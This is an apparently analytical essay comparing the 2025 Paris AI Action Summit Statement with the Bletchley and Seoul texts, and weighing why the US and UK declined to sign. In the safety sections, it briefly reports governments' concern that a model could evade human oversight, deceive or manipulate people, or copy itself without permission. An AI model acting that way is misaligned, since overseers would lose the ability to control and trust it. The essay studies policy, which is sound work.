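The evidence is still indirect. A government looking for an acceptable reason not to sign can call any short diplomatic text vague. Britain had also accepted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, although that text did not settle the division of labour either.

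## Openness, trustworthiness and information integrity

News reports often summed up the Paris Statement as a pledge of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Commentators have written much about "inclusive" but little about "open", perhaps because American officials did not obviously object to openness. Less prominent passages on false information, dominant companies, consumers and intellectual property fit JD Vance's complaints better.

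### What "open" means

The signatories apply "open" to three different things:

- **Models.** In paragraph 1 they describe the summit's solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks".
- **AI in general.** In paragraph 3 they make it a priority to ensure that "AI is open".
- **A process.** In paragraph 2 they describe the summit's approach as "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive", so here the word concerns who takes part.

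The phrase about models is the most specific. An open model is usually one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The rest of the phrase lacks an apostrophe but presumably means each country's own rules. A government could therefore restrict the release of powerful models and still comply with the Statement. eTrade for all counts this wording among the Statement's concessions to national sovereignty. The hosts also had a commercial interest in open models, since France used the summit to celebrate the French developer Mistral.

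The priority in paragraph 3 is much vaguer. Taken literally, it would rule out every closed commercial model, but nobody seems to have read it that way. It may mean that AI should be widely available, or only that open models are welcome.

### "Transparent" and "trustworthy"

"Transparent" could mean that developers disclose how they built a system, that users can find out why it produced a given answer, or that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The signatories don't specify which meaning they intend, and in paragraph 5 they promise to "continue the work on AI transparency" without identifying the work.

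Two lists of virtues in the statement end with the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The same phrase was in the title of Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, which Donald Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. Trump's advisers still wrote that AI tools "must also be trustworthy" in the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, but their main concern in that passage was keeping AI free from ideological bias.

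None of the three terms has a legal meaning that all the signatories share. The position on technical definitions is slightly better:

| Term | Technical definition | Legal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Open | No settled one. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, defined "open source AI" in October 2024, but developers dispute how much they must reveal about training data | The EU's AI Act has lighter duties for some free and open-source models |
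| Transparent | An international standard of 2022: relevant people can get appropriate information about the system | The AI Act imposes particular duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| Trustworthy | The same standard: the system can meet people's expectations in a way that others can verify | None, although the AI Act names trustworthy AI as an aim |

The standard is voluntary and its definitions are very broad. The signatories do not refer to it, so a government that accepted these words could have decided almost entirely for itself what the words required.

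### Why openness is a weak explanation

Vance used "open" or "openness" approvingly three times in Paris. According to Roll Call's transcript, he said that America wanted to begin the AI revolution "with the spirit of openness and collaboration", credited American success to an "open regulatory environment" and praised the "open marketplace of ideas". These remarks are about diplomacy, regulation and speech. He never mentioned open-source or open-weight models, so the speech does not show that he supported them. He did promise not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students" working on AI, who often depend on models they can download.

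The Action Plan goes further on open models than anything in the Paris Statement. It states, "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." It describes the choice between an open and a closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer", but says the government "should create a supportive environment for open models". It argues that start-ups can use open models without depending on one supplier, that organisations with sensitive data can run them without sending it elsewhere, and that academics need access to the weights for rigorous experiments. The White House also thought that open models could become global standards, which would give them "geostrategic value".

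However, the plan came five months after the summit. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called its move towards American open-source AI a surprise. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. The plan is therefore poor evidence of what American negotiators thought in February.

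China also gave them a possible reason for caution. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model free of charge, and Hallam notes that Nvidia's share price then fell by 17 per cent. In Paris, Vance warned against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes and said that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". His examples were CCTV and 5G equipment, but a free Chinese model also fits the warning. He was objecting to the supplier, not to openness. The Action Plan's response to Chinese models was to promote American open models and to test the Chinese ones for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

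Safety experts also disagree about open models. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reports that at the summit, the former Chinese official Fu Ying argued that open-source models can be easier to regulate. Yoshua Bengio replied that they could be easier to exploit, though he accepted that outsiders can spot their problems more easily than a closed system's. There is no report that either government raised security concerns about the statement's support for open models. A government could have had such concerns, but the wording about countries' frameworks would have addressed much of them.

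### Information integrity

In paragraph 5, the signatories write that they "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". They presumably mean mainly fake images, recordings and articles that mislead the public. They don't use the word "misinformation" or say whether "addressing" the risks means labelling such material, teaching people to recognise it or removing it.

Vance objected strongly to content removal, complaining that American companies had to deal with the EU's Digital Services Act and its "massive regulations" about "taking down content and policing so-called misinformation". He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but said it was quite different to stop an adult "from accessing an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation". The Act requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal content, and the largest ones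 to assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to elections, but it does not ban false statements as such. Vance's complaint describes how he expected the Act to work in practice more fairly than it describes the Act's wording.

Trump had already set out American policy on this subject in an order signed on 20 January 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). He accused Biden's government of infringing Americans' speech rights "under the guise of combatting" misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation". He barred federal officials from unconstitutionally abridging American citizens' free speech or facilitating such conduct, and told the attorney general to investigate what the government had done over the previous four years. According to WBHM's *A White House order claims to end 'censorship.' What does that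 mean?*, legal and political experts feared that the administration would use the order to punish perceived enemies, including researchers who study how propaganda spreads online.

Signing the Statement would not have violated this order, which applies only to federal bodies and to conduct that violates the US constitution. A promise to address AI risks does not restrict anyone's speech. The difficulty was political, because the words "keep addressing" imply that a signatory approves of work already under way, and the attorney general had just received instructions to investigate much of what the United States had done in this field. Of all the promises in the Statement, this one is the hardest to reconcile with official US policy in force before 11 February.

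Still, Washington could arguably have accepted the line. Vance said that foreign adversaries had used AI to "rewrite history" and that authoritarian regimes had used it to create propaganda, and he promised to block such efforts. An American negotiator could have read "information integrity" as covering that. But the administration tended to distrust such terms. In the Action Plan, it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to "eliminate references to misinformation", DEI and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. All three are close to subjects in the Paris text, though the instruction dates from July, after the summit.

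No press report names the information integrity passage as a reason for the American refusal. Hallam comes closest, quoting Vance's remark about misinformation in a passage on why the United States declined to sign, but does not connect it to paragraph 5. Tasioulas and colleagues discuss the Statement alongside both the speech and the censorship order, but their examples of wording that might offend American ideas of free speech are inclusion and international frameworks. The conflict over information integrity is therefore a fairly strong inference from the two texts.

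Britain had much less reason to object. It has its own law on harmful online content, the Online Safety Act. Tasioulas and colleagues think Vance probably had this law in mind when he criticised foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact called for bolder government action on AI-generated misinformation in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). It criticised Britain for not signing, but did not suggest that the line on information integrity was the reason.

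### Market concentration

Vance shared the aim of "avoiding market concentration", partly because he feared that dominant companies would use AI to "censor or control users' thoughts". He differed from many Europeans on the cause. He argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a small competitor out of business. His argument implies that the way to avoid concentration is to regulate less. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation.

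The signatories do not say how they would avoid it. A European official would probably think of competition law, or of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms, most of them American, may treat their rivals and users. eTrade for all concludes that the big AI companies could not have been particularly pleased with the summit's outcome, and that a divide is growing between the United States, where most of them are based, and everyone else. A negotiator who had heard Vance say that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter foreign rules on its companies might have worried about how others would use the phrase.

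The administration's intentions were unclear. Tasioulas and colleagues point out that Vance had once called for breaking up Google and had admired Lina Khan, who pursued large technology companies as head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer regulator. By the time of the summit, Khan was leaving and her successor had signalled a retreat from her policies. In July the White House ordered a review of the FTC's earlier investigations to make sure they did not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation".

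The statement's wording on market concentration is mild and appears in a priority about making innovation thrive. The United States could have signed it and interpreted it in its own way, and no report says that the United States objected to this line.

### Consumers and intellectual property

Paragraph 4's list of subjects for a "global reflection" ends with the protection of consumers and of intellectual property rights. The signatories promise only to include both in the discussion.

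Vance's speech came closest to a consumer issue when he attacked the EU's data law, the GDPR, which he said left smaller firms facing "endless legal compliance costs" or massive fines. The Statement never mentions privacy or personal data, so it is a poor match for that complaint. The FTC review suggests that the administration wanted to limit some consumer cases against AI companies, but it also came later.

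Intellectual property is more complicated because AI companies have opposing interests in it. Writers, artists and publishers want to be paid when developers train models on their work, and stronger copyright would make training more expensive. But developers also own valuable designs and trade secrets, and Vance promised to protect American AI and chip technology "from theft and misuse". The phrase in paragraph 4 covers both interests, so the United States had reasons both to welcome it and to worry about it. As with market concentration, an American objection to either item is only an inference.

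### Whether Britain could have found this "too restrictive"

Downing Street's concern about "opportunity and security", which Lloyd and colleagues reported, is compatible with the unnamed source's remark to the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", since a text that restricts AI too much would fall short on opportunity. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) quotes the minister responsible for AI as saying "there were areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". This differs slightly from the official complaints about omissions, because it suggests that Britain also disliked something in the text.

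Of these passages, the one on intellectual property is the most likely to have drawn a British objection. Britain was deciding whether to change its copyright law for AI. A public consultation, open until 25 February 2025, proposed letting developers train models on copyright works unless the owners opted out. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, quoted Matt Clifford, who had written the government's AI plan, as saying that the uncertainty had "gone on too long"; he thought it was hindering innovation. Ministers might have preferred not to endorse the protection of intellectual property two weeks before the consultation closed, because rights holders could have cited the endorsement against them. But ministers also maintained that their proposal would help rights holders, and agreeing to reflect on intellectual property would not have settled the copyright question.

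The wording on market concentration and consumer protection is less likely to have prompted the UK's objection. Its Parliament had passed a law in 2024 that gave the competition regulator new powers over both, including powers aimed at the largest technology companies. The promise to work on transparency could have led to new duties for developers, but only if a government chose to impose them.

The word "regulation" does not appear in the declaration, but Queen Mary University of London's commentary describes it as a call for regulation, and an official who read it that way could well have thought it too restrictive. "Too restrictive" makes more sense as a comment on where Britain feared the text would lead than on any limit it contains, unless the source had seen an earlier draft or was thinking of a passage that Britain had failed to change.

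## Safety content compared with the Bletchley and Seoul texts

British ministers said that the Paris Statement did too little on national security, which is almost the opposite of calling it too restrictive. Readers can check this complaint against the closing texts of Bletchley and Seoul, because the British and American governments had accepted both texts and they deal with the same technology.

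### What the signatories wrote about safety in Paris

The text released by the Élysée uses "safe" or "safety" six times in 793 words. Two of these uses are in lists of adjectives that end "safe, secure and trustworthy". Paragraph 4 lists safety first among the subjects for a "global reflection".

The other three are in paragraph 5, which is 69 words long. The signatories first link the benefits of AI to "advancing Trust and Safety". Technology companies use the name "Trust and Safety" for the teams that handle fraud and abuse on their platforms. The signatories then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and note the voluntary commitments from those meetings.

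"Commend" is stronger praise than some critics acknowledged, but it applies to past work. In the next sentence, the signatories promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency, and they make no such promise about safety.

The word "risks" appears only in that sentence, and the Statement does not suggest anywhere else that AI could be dangerous. It does not mention testing models either. The closest it comes is the word "audit", in a list of fields where the Public Interest AI platform will support projects.

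### What the two governments had accepted before

The Bletchley Declaration says that frontier AI models pose particular risks, partly because nobody fully understands what they can do. Harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system may do things its developers never wanted. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

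They also said that companies developing unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, including by testing them, and that governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and base their policies on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at the University of Cambridge, welcomed the text at the time. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he saw in it an international consensus that frontier systems carry significant risks.

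The Seoul summit produced three texts, all reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which has a safety section of more than 600 words.

The ministers described two capabilities that could pose severe risks:

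- A model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could evade human oversight. It might get around its safeguards, deceive or manipulate people, or copy and adapt itself without permission.

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments accepted a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations", or tests by people outside the company that built the model. They also listed factors an assessment might consider, including a model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and the setting in which people use it. Their safety institutes would share test data and work together on testing guidelines.

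### The texts side by side

The frequency of three words in each text gives a rough measure of the change. The figures below are rates per thousand words, with the number of occurrences in brackets. They exclude titles, footnotes, annexes and lists of signatories.

| Text | Length | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" or "risks" | "Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1,135 words | 13.2 (15) | 15.9 (18) | 7.0 (8) |
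| Seoul Declaration | 682 words | 17.6 (12) | 5.9 (4) | 2.9 (2) |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 1,771 words | 14.1 (25) | 12.4 (22) | 7.3 (13) |
| Paris Statement | 793 words | 7.6 (6) | 1.3 (1) | 0 (0) |

Safety vocabulary fell by about half between the Bletchley and Paris statements, and the word "risk" almost disappeared. The loss of "risk" is more telling, because a drafter who uses that word normally has to say what the risk is, while "safe" can easily go in a list of virtues or the name of a summit.

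The Seoul Declaration shows the limits of such a count. It has the highest rate for "safety" of the four, mainly because leaders repeated the formula "safety, innovation and inclusivity" and named several institutions. They described no particular danger. A comparison of topics brings this out better:

| Topic | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris Statement |
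|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliberate misuse | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Biological or chemical dangers | Yes, as "biotechnology" | No | Yes, as weapons | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Catastrophic" harm | Yes | No | No, but "severe" risks | No |
| Existential risk or extinction | No | No | No | No |
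| Testing of models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI safety institutes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special responsibility of developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk thresholds | No | No | Yes | No |
| False or deceptive content | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The Paris Statement covers only one of the twelve topics. Among the leaders' texts, though, much of the drop had already happened in Seoul, where the declaration covered three. The Seoul declaration could be brief because the annex dealt with safety science and the ministers' text followed a day later. The Paris Statement had no comparable accompanying texts. CSIS judged that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the Paris summit's official documents.

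### The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul

A risk threshold is a level of danger, defined in advance, at which a developer or government must act, for example by adding safeguards or holding back a release. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists several that companies have set for themselves. A model reaches Microsoft's lower threshold for cyberattacks if it gives people of low or medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. One of the tests set by Magic, a smaller developer, is whether a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less.

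In Seoul, ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the French summit. Governments could keep that promise by circulating a proposal that nobody adopted. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day of the summit, made it sound firmer, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set those at which risks become severe.

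According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the OECD and the Safe AI Forum were among the bodies that then did preparatory work, setting up working groups and asking for public comments. In a consultation report published in January 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit, asked those going to Paris to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary promises.

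The Paris statement contains no mention of thresholds and no new date for them. Transformer had pointed out this omission when it published the leaked draft days earlier. Almost a year later, Jackson and colleagues wrote that no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds existed. Little had changed by September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities alone.

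This is only partly the fault of the drafting in Paris. Thresholds are hard to define, because a model's score on a hacking test is, by itself, weak evidence of how much damage criminals will do with the model. A sentence in the Statement would not have solved that problem, but it would have kept the task on the agenda of the only series of summits that had taken it up. The United States and Britain had made the same promise in Seoul, so neither was well placed to complain that others had let it lapse, and neither did so publicly.

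### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments asked for a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. In Seoul, ministers looked forward to the final version "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France", and Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published it shortly before that summit opened. According to Anthropic, the American AI developer, nearly 100 experts contributed and found that general-purpose AI could add meaningfully to the risk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

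The Paris signatories named "science" as one of their three main principles but did not mention the report. The report was little more prominent at the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls in his commentary for RUSI that the organisers put discussion of it in a back room. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, describes banners in the main hall advertising "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Torchio was struck that the final text had no substantial commitments on safety even though the finished report was available.

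Despite this treatment, a second edition of the report came out in February 2026. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan referred to "the success of the landmark Summits" at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Forewords are usually polite, but the British government could have left Paris off the list if it believed that summit had betrayed the safety agenda.

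### The companies' safety frameworks

The Paris signatories acknowledged only one part of the earlier work, the companies' promises, in the clause that begins "we note". In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, had promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit, according to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would state which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Others joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, four days before the Paris Statement came out.

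The Paris statement used the weak verb "note" for companies' safety commitments, as leaders in Seoul, including those of the United States and Britain, had done for the same commitments. Jovan Kurbalija, in his commentary for eTrade for all, took the verb as proof that the Paris summit had given up on safety, but the circumstances had changed more than the wording. The commitments were new in Seoul, so leaders could do little except note them. They had just fallen due when the Paris summit met, and governments could have asked which companies had delivered.

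CSIS reports that many of the companies had complied by the time of the summit, but that none presented its framework there. They showed off new products instead. Campos and Touzet say that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that people who wanted to discuss the frameworks met in hotels around the city.

Compliance was still incomplete nine months later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 companies that had signed by then and finds that eight, including all three Chinese ones, had published nothing. The other 12 match the count in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), where experts found that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025.

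The frameworks that do exist are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave low scores to the 12 they graded, using 65 criteria drawn from industries with decades of experience managing serious risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers found it difficult to predict from a framework what a company would decide, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. They thought this was natural in such a young field.

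An early draft of the Paris text included a promise to monitor progress on these commitments. The final text omitted it, so the signatories had no agreed way to check who had complied, and the checking was left to campaigners and researchers.

### The argument about the shift away from safety

Critics whom journalists often quoted together had different complaints about the text. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft consisted of "platitudes" and had nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI said that the signatories had ignored the global security risks of superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people), while the heads of leading companies openly admitted that such systems could end all life on Earth.

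Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to require by law that companies be transparent about their safety plans, and to arrange for outside testers to measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons or act dangerously on their own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a law, since it had already published a safety plan and the law would also apply to its rivals. Vance had warned the summit about large companies that ask for safety regulation. This does not make Amodei's proposal wrong, and unlike most critics, he described what a better text could have contained.

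Others objected that the signatories had also neglected harms AI was already causing. Davies's Euronews report *'Devoid of any meaning'* quotes David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who said the text "doesn't adequately speak to the sort of real-world risks and harms" that researchers see.

The change also had defenders. Kurbalija argued that Bletchley had focused attention on speculative, long-term risks, and that Paris brought the discussion back to jobs, consumer protection and the power of a few large companies. Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on the ethics of AI, welcomed the shift from what they called "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats to sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work. In their view, putting workers first requires governments to stop treating all AI regulation as a matter of safety.

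MacCarthy (2025) makes this case most pointedly in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. He teaches at Georgetown University and considers existential risk a distraction from real, urgent dangers. He argues that politicians adopted the flexible phrase "AI safety" so that they could discuss practical risks without offending people who fear extinction. He regretted the American and British refusals because he thought two more signatures would have ended discussion of the subject for good.

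The earlier texts were less extreme than all three suggest. None of the texts contains the word "existential" or mentions extinction. MacCarthy claims that the Seoul summit dealt with safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", yet two of the three main headings in the ministers' text are innovation and inclusivity. He could answer that "catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" were euphemisms for extinction. Some of the drafters plausibly meant them that way, but ministers in Seoul defined loss of control by specific behaviour that testers can look for, such as a model deceiving its overseers.

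The Paris text also falls short by MacCarthy's own list of real risks: help for amateurs who want to make chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and cyberattacks. All three are close to risks named in the Bletchley text, but the Paris text keeps only disinformation. It also omits testing models for these dangers, which MacCarthy wants governments to continue.

The Paris Statement also says little about present-day harms. On jobs, it recognises a need for observatories, and it lists consumer protection among subjects for reflection. The Bletchley Declaration said that fairness, bias and privacy needed attention, but none of these words appears in the Paris Statement. The shift that Kurbalija and the Oxford ethicists welcomed is much easier to find in the summit's programme and speeches than in the Statement itself.

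Their better argument is that a summit of more than a thousand people has a limited number of sessions, so time spent on hypothetical disasters leaves less for workers or poorer countries. Some critics partly agree. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the next summit back to Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risks with inclusion and social harms would confuse both, and he wanted a separate process for security. Campos and Touzet discuss a proposal for summits with two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for its public benefits. If the subjects should be handled separately, a short general statement need not cover frontier risks in depth, but it could still have said where that work would continue.

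These risks have since become harder to call speculative, at least for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a November 2025 investigation in which Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. Governments had named cybersecurity as a concern at Bletchley two years earlier.

### What this explains about Washington

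The safety passages explain very little about the American refusal. Existential risk, which the United States reportedly wanted kept out, had never been in a summit text, so the hosts gave up nothing by omitting it. The Paris statement also dropped the earlier references to catastrophic harm and loss of control. The remaining safety material was praise for two summits that Joe Biden's officials had attended and a verb that Biden himself had accepted in Seoul. Trump's officials may have disliked praising either meeting, but nobody has reported that they said so.

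Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Euronews that the text lacked substance and that "this weakness led countries not to sign". According to CSIS, his institute had urged governments not to sign, so he had a reason to interpret the refusals as agreement. His explanation is close to Britain's official reasons, but it does not fit the US vice president's statement to the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

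Bradley came closer to predicting both decisions. He doubted that Washington had an interest in signing a text like the draft, and said that if it refused, "the UK should strongly consider also declining". His reason was that the text lacked substance.

### Testing Britain's complaint about national security

The British complaint accurately describes the text. The noun "security" does not appear in the Paris Statement, and "secure" appears only in the two lists of adjectives. The statement does not mention that AI could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or a terrorist make a pathogen.

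But the phrase "national security" is missing from the Bletchley and Seoul texts as well, so if Britain had insisted on it, it would have been asking for something its own summit had not produced. More likely, Britain wanted the substance rather than the phrase. Its government soon indicated what it meant by security when it said, in a passage MacCarthy quotes, that the AI Security Institute's new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

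The limit to civil uses did not rule out subjects such as chemical weapons, since anyone can ask a public chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The Seoul Ministerial Statement covers this case. It discusses managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which excludes systems that armies build for themselves, and considers what non-state actors might do with such a model. The passage refers to existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from such groups, so no government took on a new duty.

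At least three kinds of security wording were therefore available in Paris:

- **The Bletchley wording.** Governments could have repeated their concern about misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Of the 58 countries that backed the Paris Statement, 44 had already accepted this, in their own name or through the EU, and China was among them.
- **The Seoul wording.** Ministers from 21 of the 58 had accepted the passage on chemical and biological weapons. This would have been harder to agree, since China took part in the Seoul summit but did not join the ministers' text.
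- **A reference to work done for the Paris summit.** France's cybersecurity agency published a joint risk analysis, ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), under the summit's own banner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed it, as did South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the Dutch intelligence service AIVD. The signatories of the Statement could have welcomed it in a sentence, as they did with the energy observatory.

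The larger attendance in Paris does little to justify leaving all of this out, since many of the governments had accepted similar language before. Either the French hosts did not want the summit to be about danger, or they expected someone to object. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", which is evidence for the first explanation.

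The cybersecurity paper can also be used to argue against Britain. If the government could sign a document on AI and security at the same summit, it had less reason to reject the leaders' text for not covering the subject. Twycross instead cited the cybersecurity agreement in her July 2025 letter as evidence that Britain was still cooperating. Both arguments are reasonable. A paper by technical agencies is useful to engineers, but it lacks the political weight of a text that heads of government endorse.

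Some observers saw Britain's refusal to sign as a defence of the approach it had begun at Bletchley. Campos and Touzet thought it could show a willingness to defend that legacy. Kurbalija, who was glad to see the legacy go, also linked the decision to Britain's diplomatic investment in AI safety and read the prime minister's absence from Paris as a sign of unease. This interpretation goes beyond what the government said. Its published objections concerned security and governance, and it did not complain that the thresholds had been dropped or that the signatories had ignored the International AI Safety Report.

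Two Liberal Democrat peers pressed the government on this in a House of Lords debate on 29 April (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain was going backwards after Bletchley and Seoul. Lord Vallance replied that it was "most certainly not" and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute. Baroness Kramer then asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details". She assumed that Britain objected to something in the text, and he did not correct her by saying that the problem was what the text lacked, perhaps only because he had no briefing on the point.

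The strongest reason to doubt that the security gap alone explains the refusal is that other governments signed the same thin text. Of the ten countries that had joined the Seoul Declaration, eight backed the Paris Statement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Several of the eight had their own safety institutes, and all had accepted the Seoul ministers' passage on chemical and biological weapons nine months earlier.

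## Similar wording that both governments signed in 2024 and 2026

The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain most of the words that the United States reportedly objected to in Paris. The United States and Britain accepted those texts in 2023 and 2024, declined the Paris Statement in February 2025, and a year later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, the closing text of the next summit. A word is less likely to explain why a government refused to sign in Paris if that government has signed another text containing it, provided that the same people were in charge both times.

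### Inclusion, sustainability and the UN at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration uses "inclusive" six times, once more than the Paris statement. In the copy published by the UK government, the signatories noted "the importance of inclusive AI" and welcomed efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation". They wanted AI to help with biodiversity and climate, to strengthen work towards the SDGs, and to be used "in an inclusive manner in our countries and globally". The words "in our countries" extend inclusion to groups within a country, which is closer to the American domestic meaning than most of the Paris wording. The signatories said little about the UN itself and referred instead to "existing international fora", which could equally mean the G7 or the OECD.

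In Seoul, leaders made inclusivity one of three linked goals, alongside safety and innovation. According to the Australian government's copy of the Seoul Declaration, they called for governance frameworks that "promote socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and for "environmentally sustainable development" throughout the life of AI systems. They supported uses of AI that advance the SDGs. They also sought to work with "the UN and its bodies", welcomed the talks on the Global Digital Compact and looked forward to a report from the UN's advisory body on AI.

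The next day, ministers wrote that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably", including with "vulnerable groups". "Equitably" is a form of "equity", the DEI word that the Paris text lacks. They asked developers to consider their environmental footprint and encouraged companies to use low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres. They wanted AI developed in line with "applicable domestic and international frameworks", which is very close to the phrase that The Times said Washington wanted removed in Paris. They also promised to safeguard intellectual property rights, one of the few items in the Paris text that might have worried Britain.

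The Seoul wording is stronger on most of these subjects. Leaders in Seoul wanted governance frameworks to promote gender diversity, while the Paris signatories only listed gender equality as a topic for reflection. The Paris wording is stronger only on the UN. Its signatories renewed the Compact's promise of two new bodies, but governments in Seoul had only welcomed talks about the Compact.

### Two changes of government

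Both governments that signed in Seoul had left office before the Paris summit. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025.

The earlier texts are weak evidence of what the United States objected to in 2025, because the Biden administration had agreed to them. Trump's officials were undoing Biden's AI policy and may have disliked a phrase because Biden had accepted it. But the texts do show that an American government could have signed what the French hosts wrote. The wording had hardly changed since Seoul, so the United States probably refused because of a change in Washington.

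Trump's first administration is a better precedent. CSIS notes that the administration welcomed the G20's "human-centered" AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. It had also endorsed the OECD's principles, the first of which concerns inclusive growth and sustainable development. Trump's hostility to such language in AI texts was therefore fairly new in 2025.

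The earlier texts are more useful as evidence about Britain. If a phrase found in both the Seoul and Paris texts had stopped Britain from signing in Paris, Labour ministers would have been rejecting wording that their Conservative predecessors had signed nine months earlier. That is conceivable for the wording on intellectual property, because the copyright consultation was then under way. It is very unlikely for the wording on inclusion, the environment or the UN, because Labour had itself accepted the Global Digital Compact and was about to support the French coalition on sustainable AI.

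### The New Delhi Declaration

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. Daily Sabah's early report, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), gives 86 countries and two organisations, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), published in March, gives 91 countries and organisations, so some governments probably joined late.

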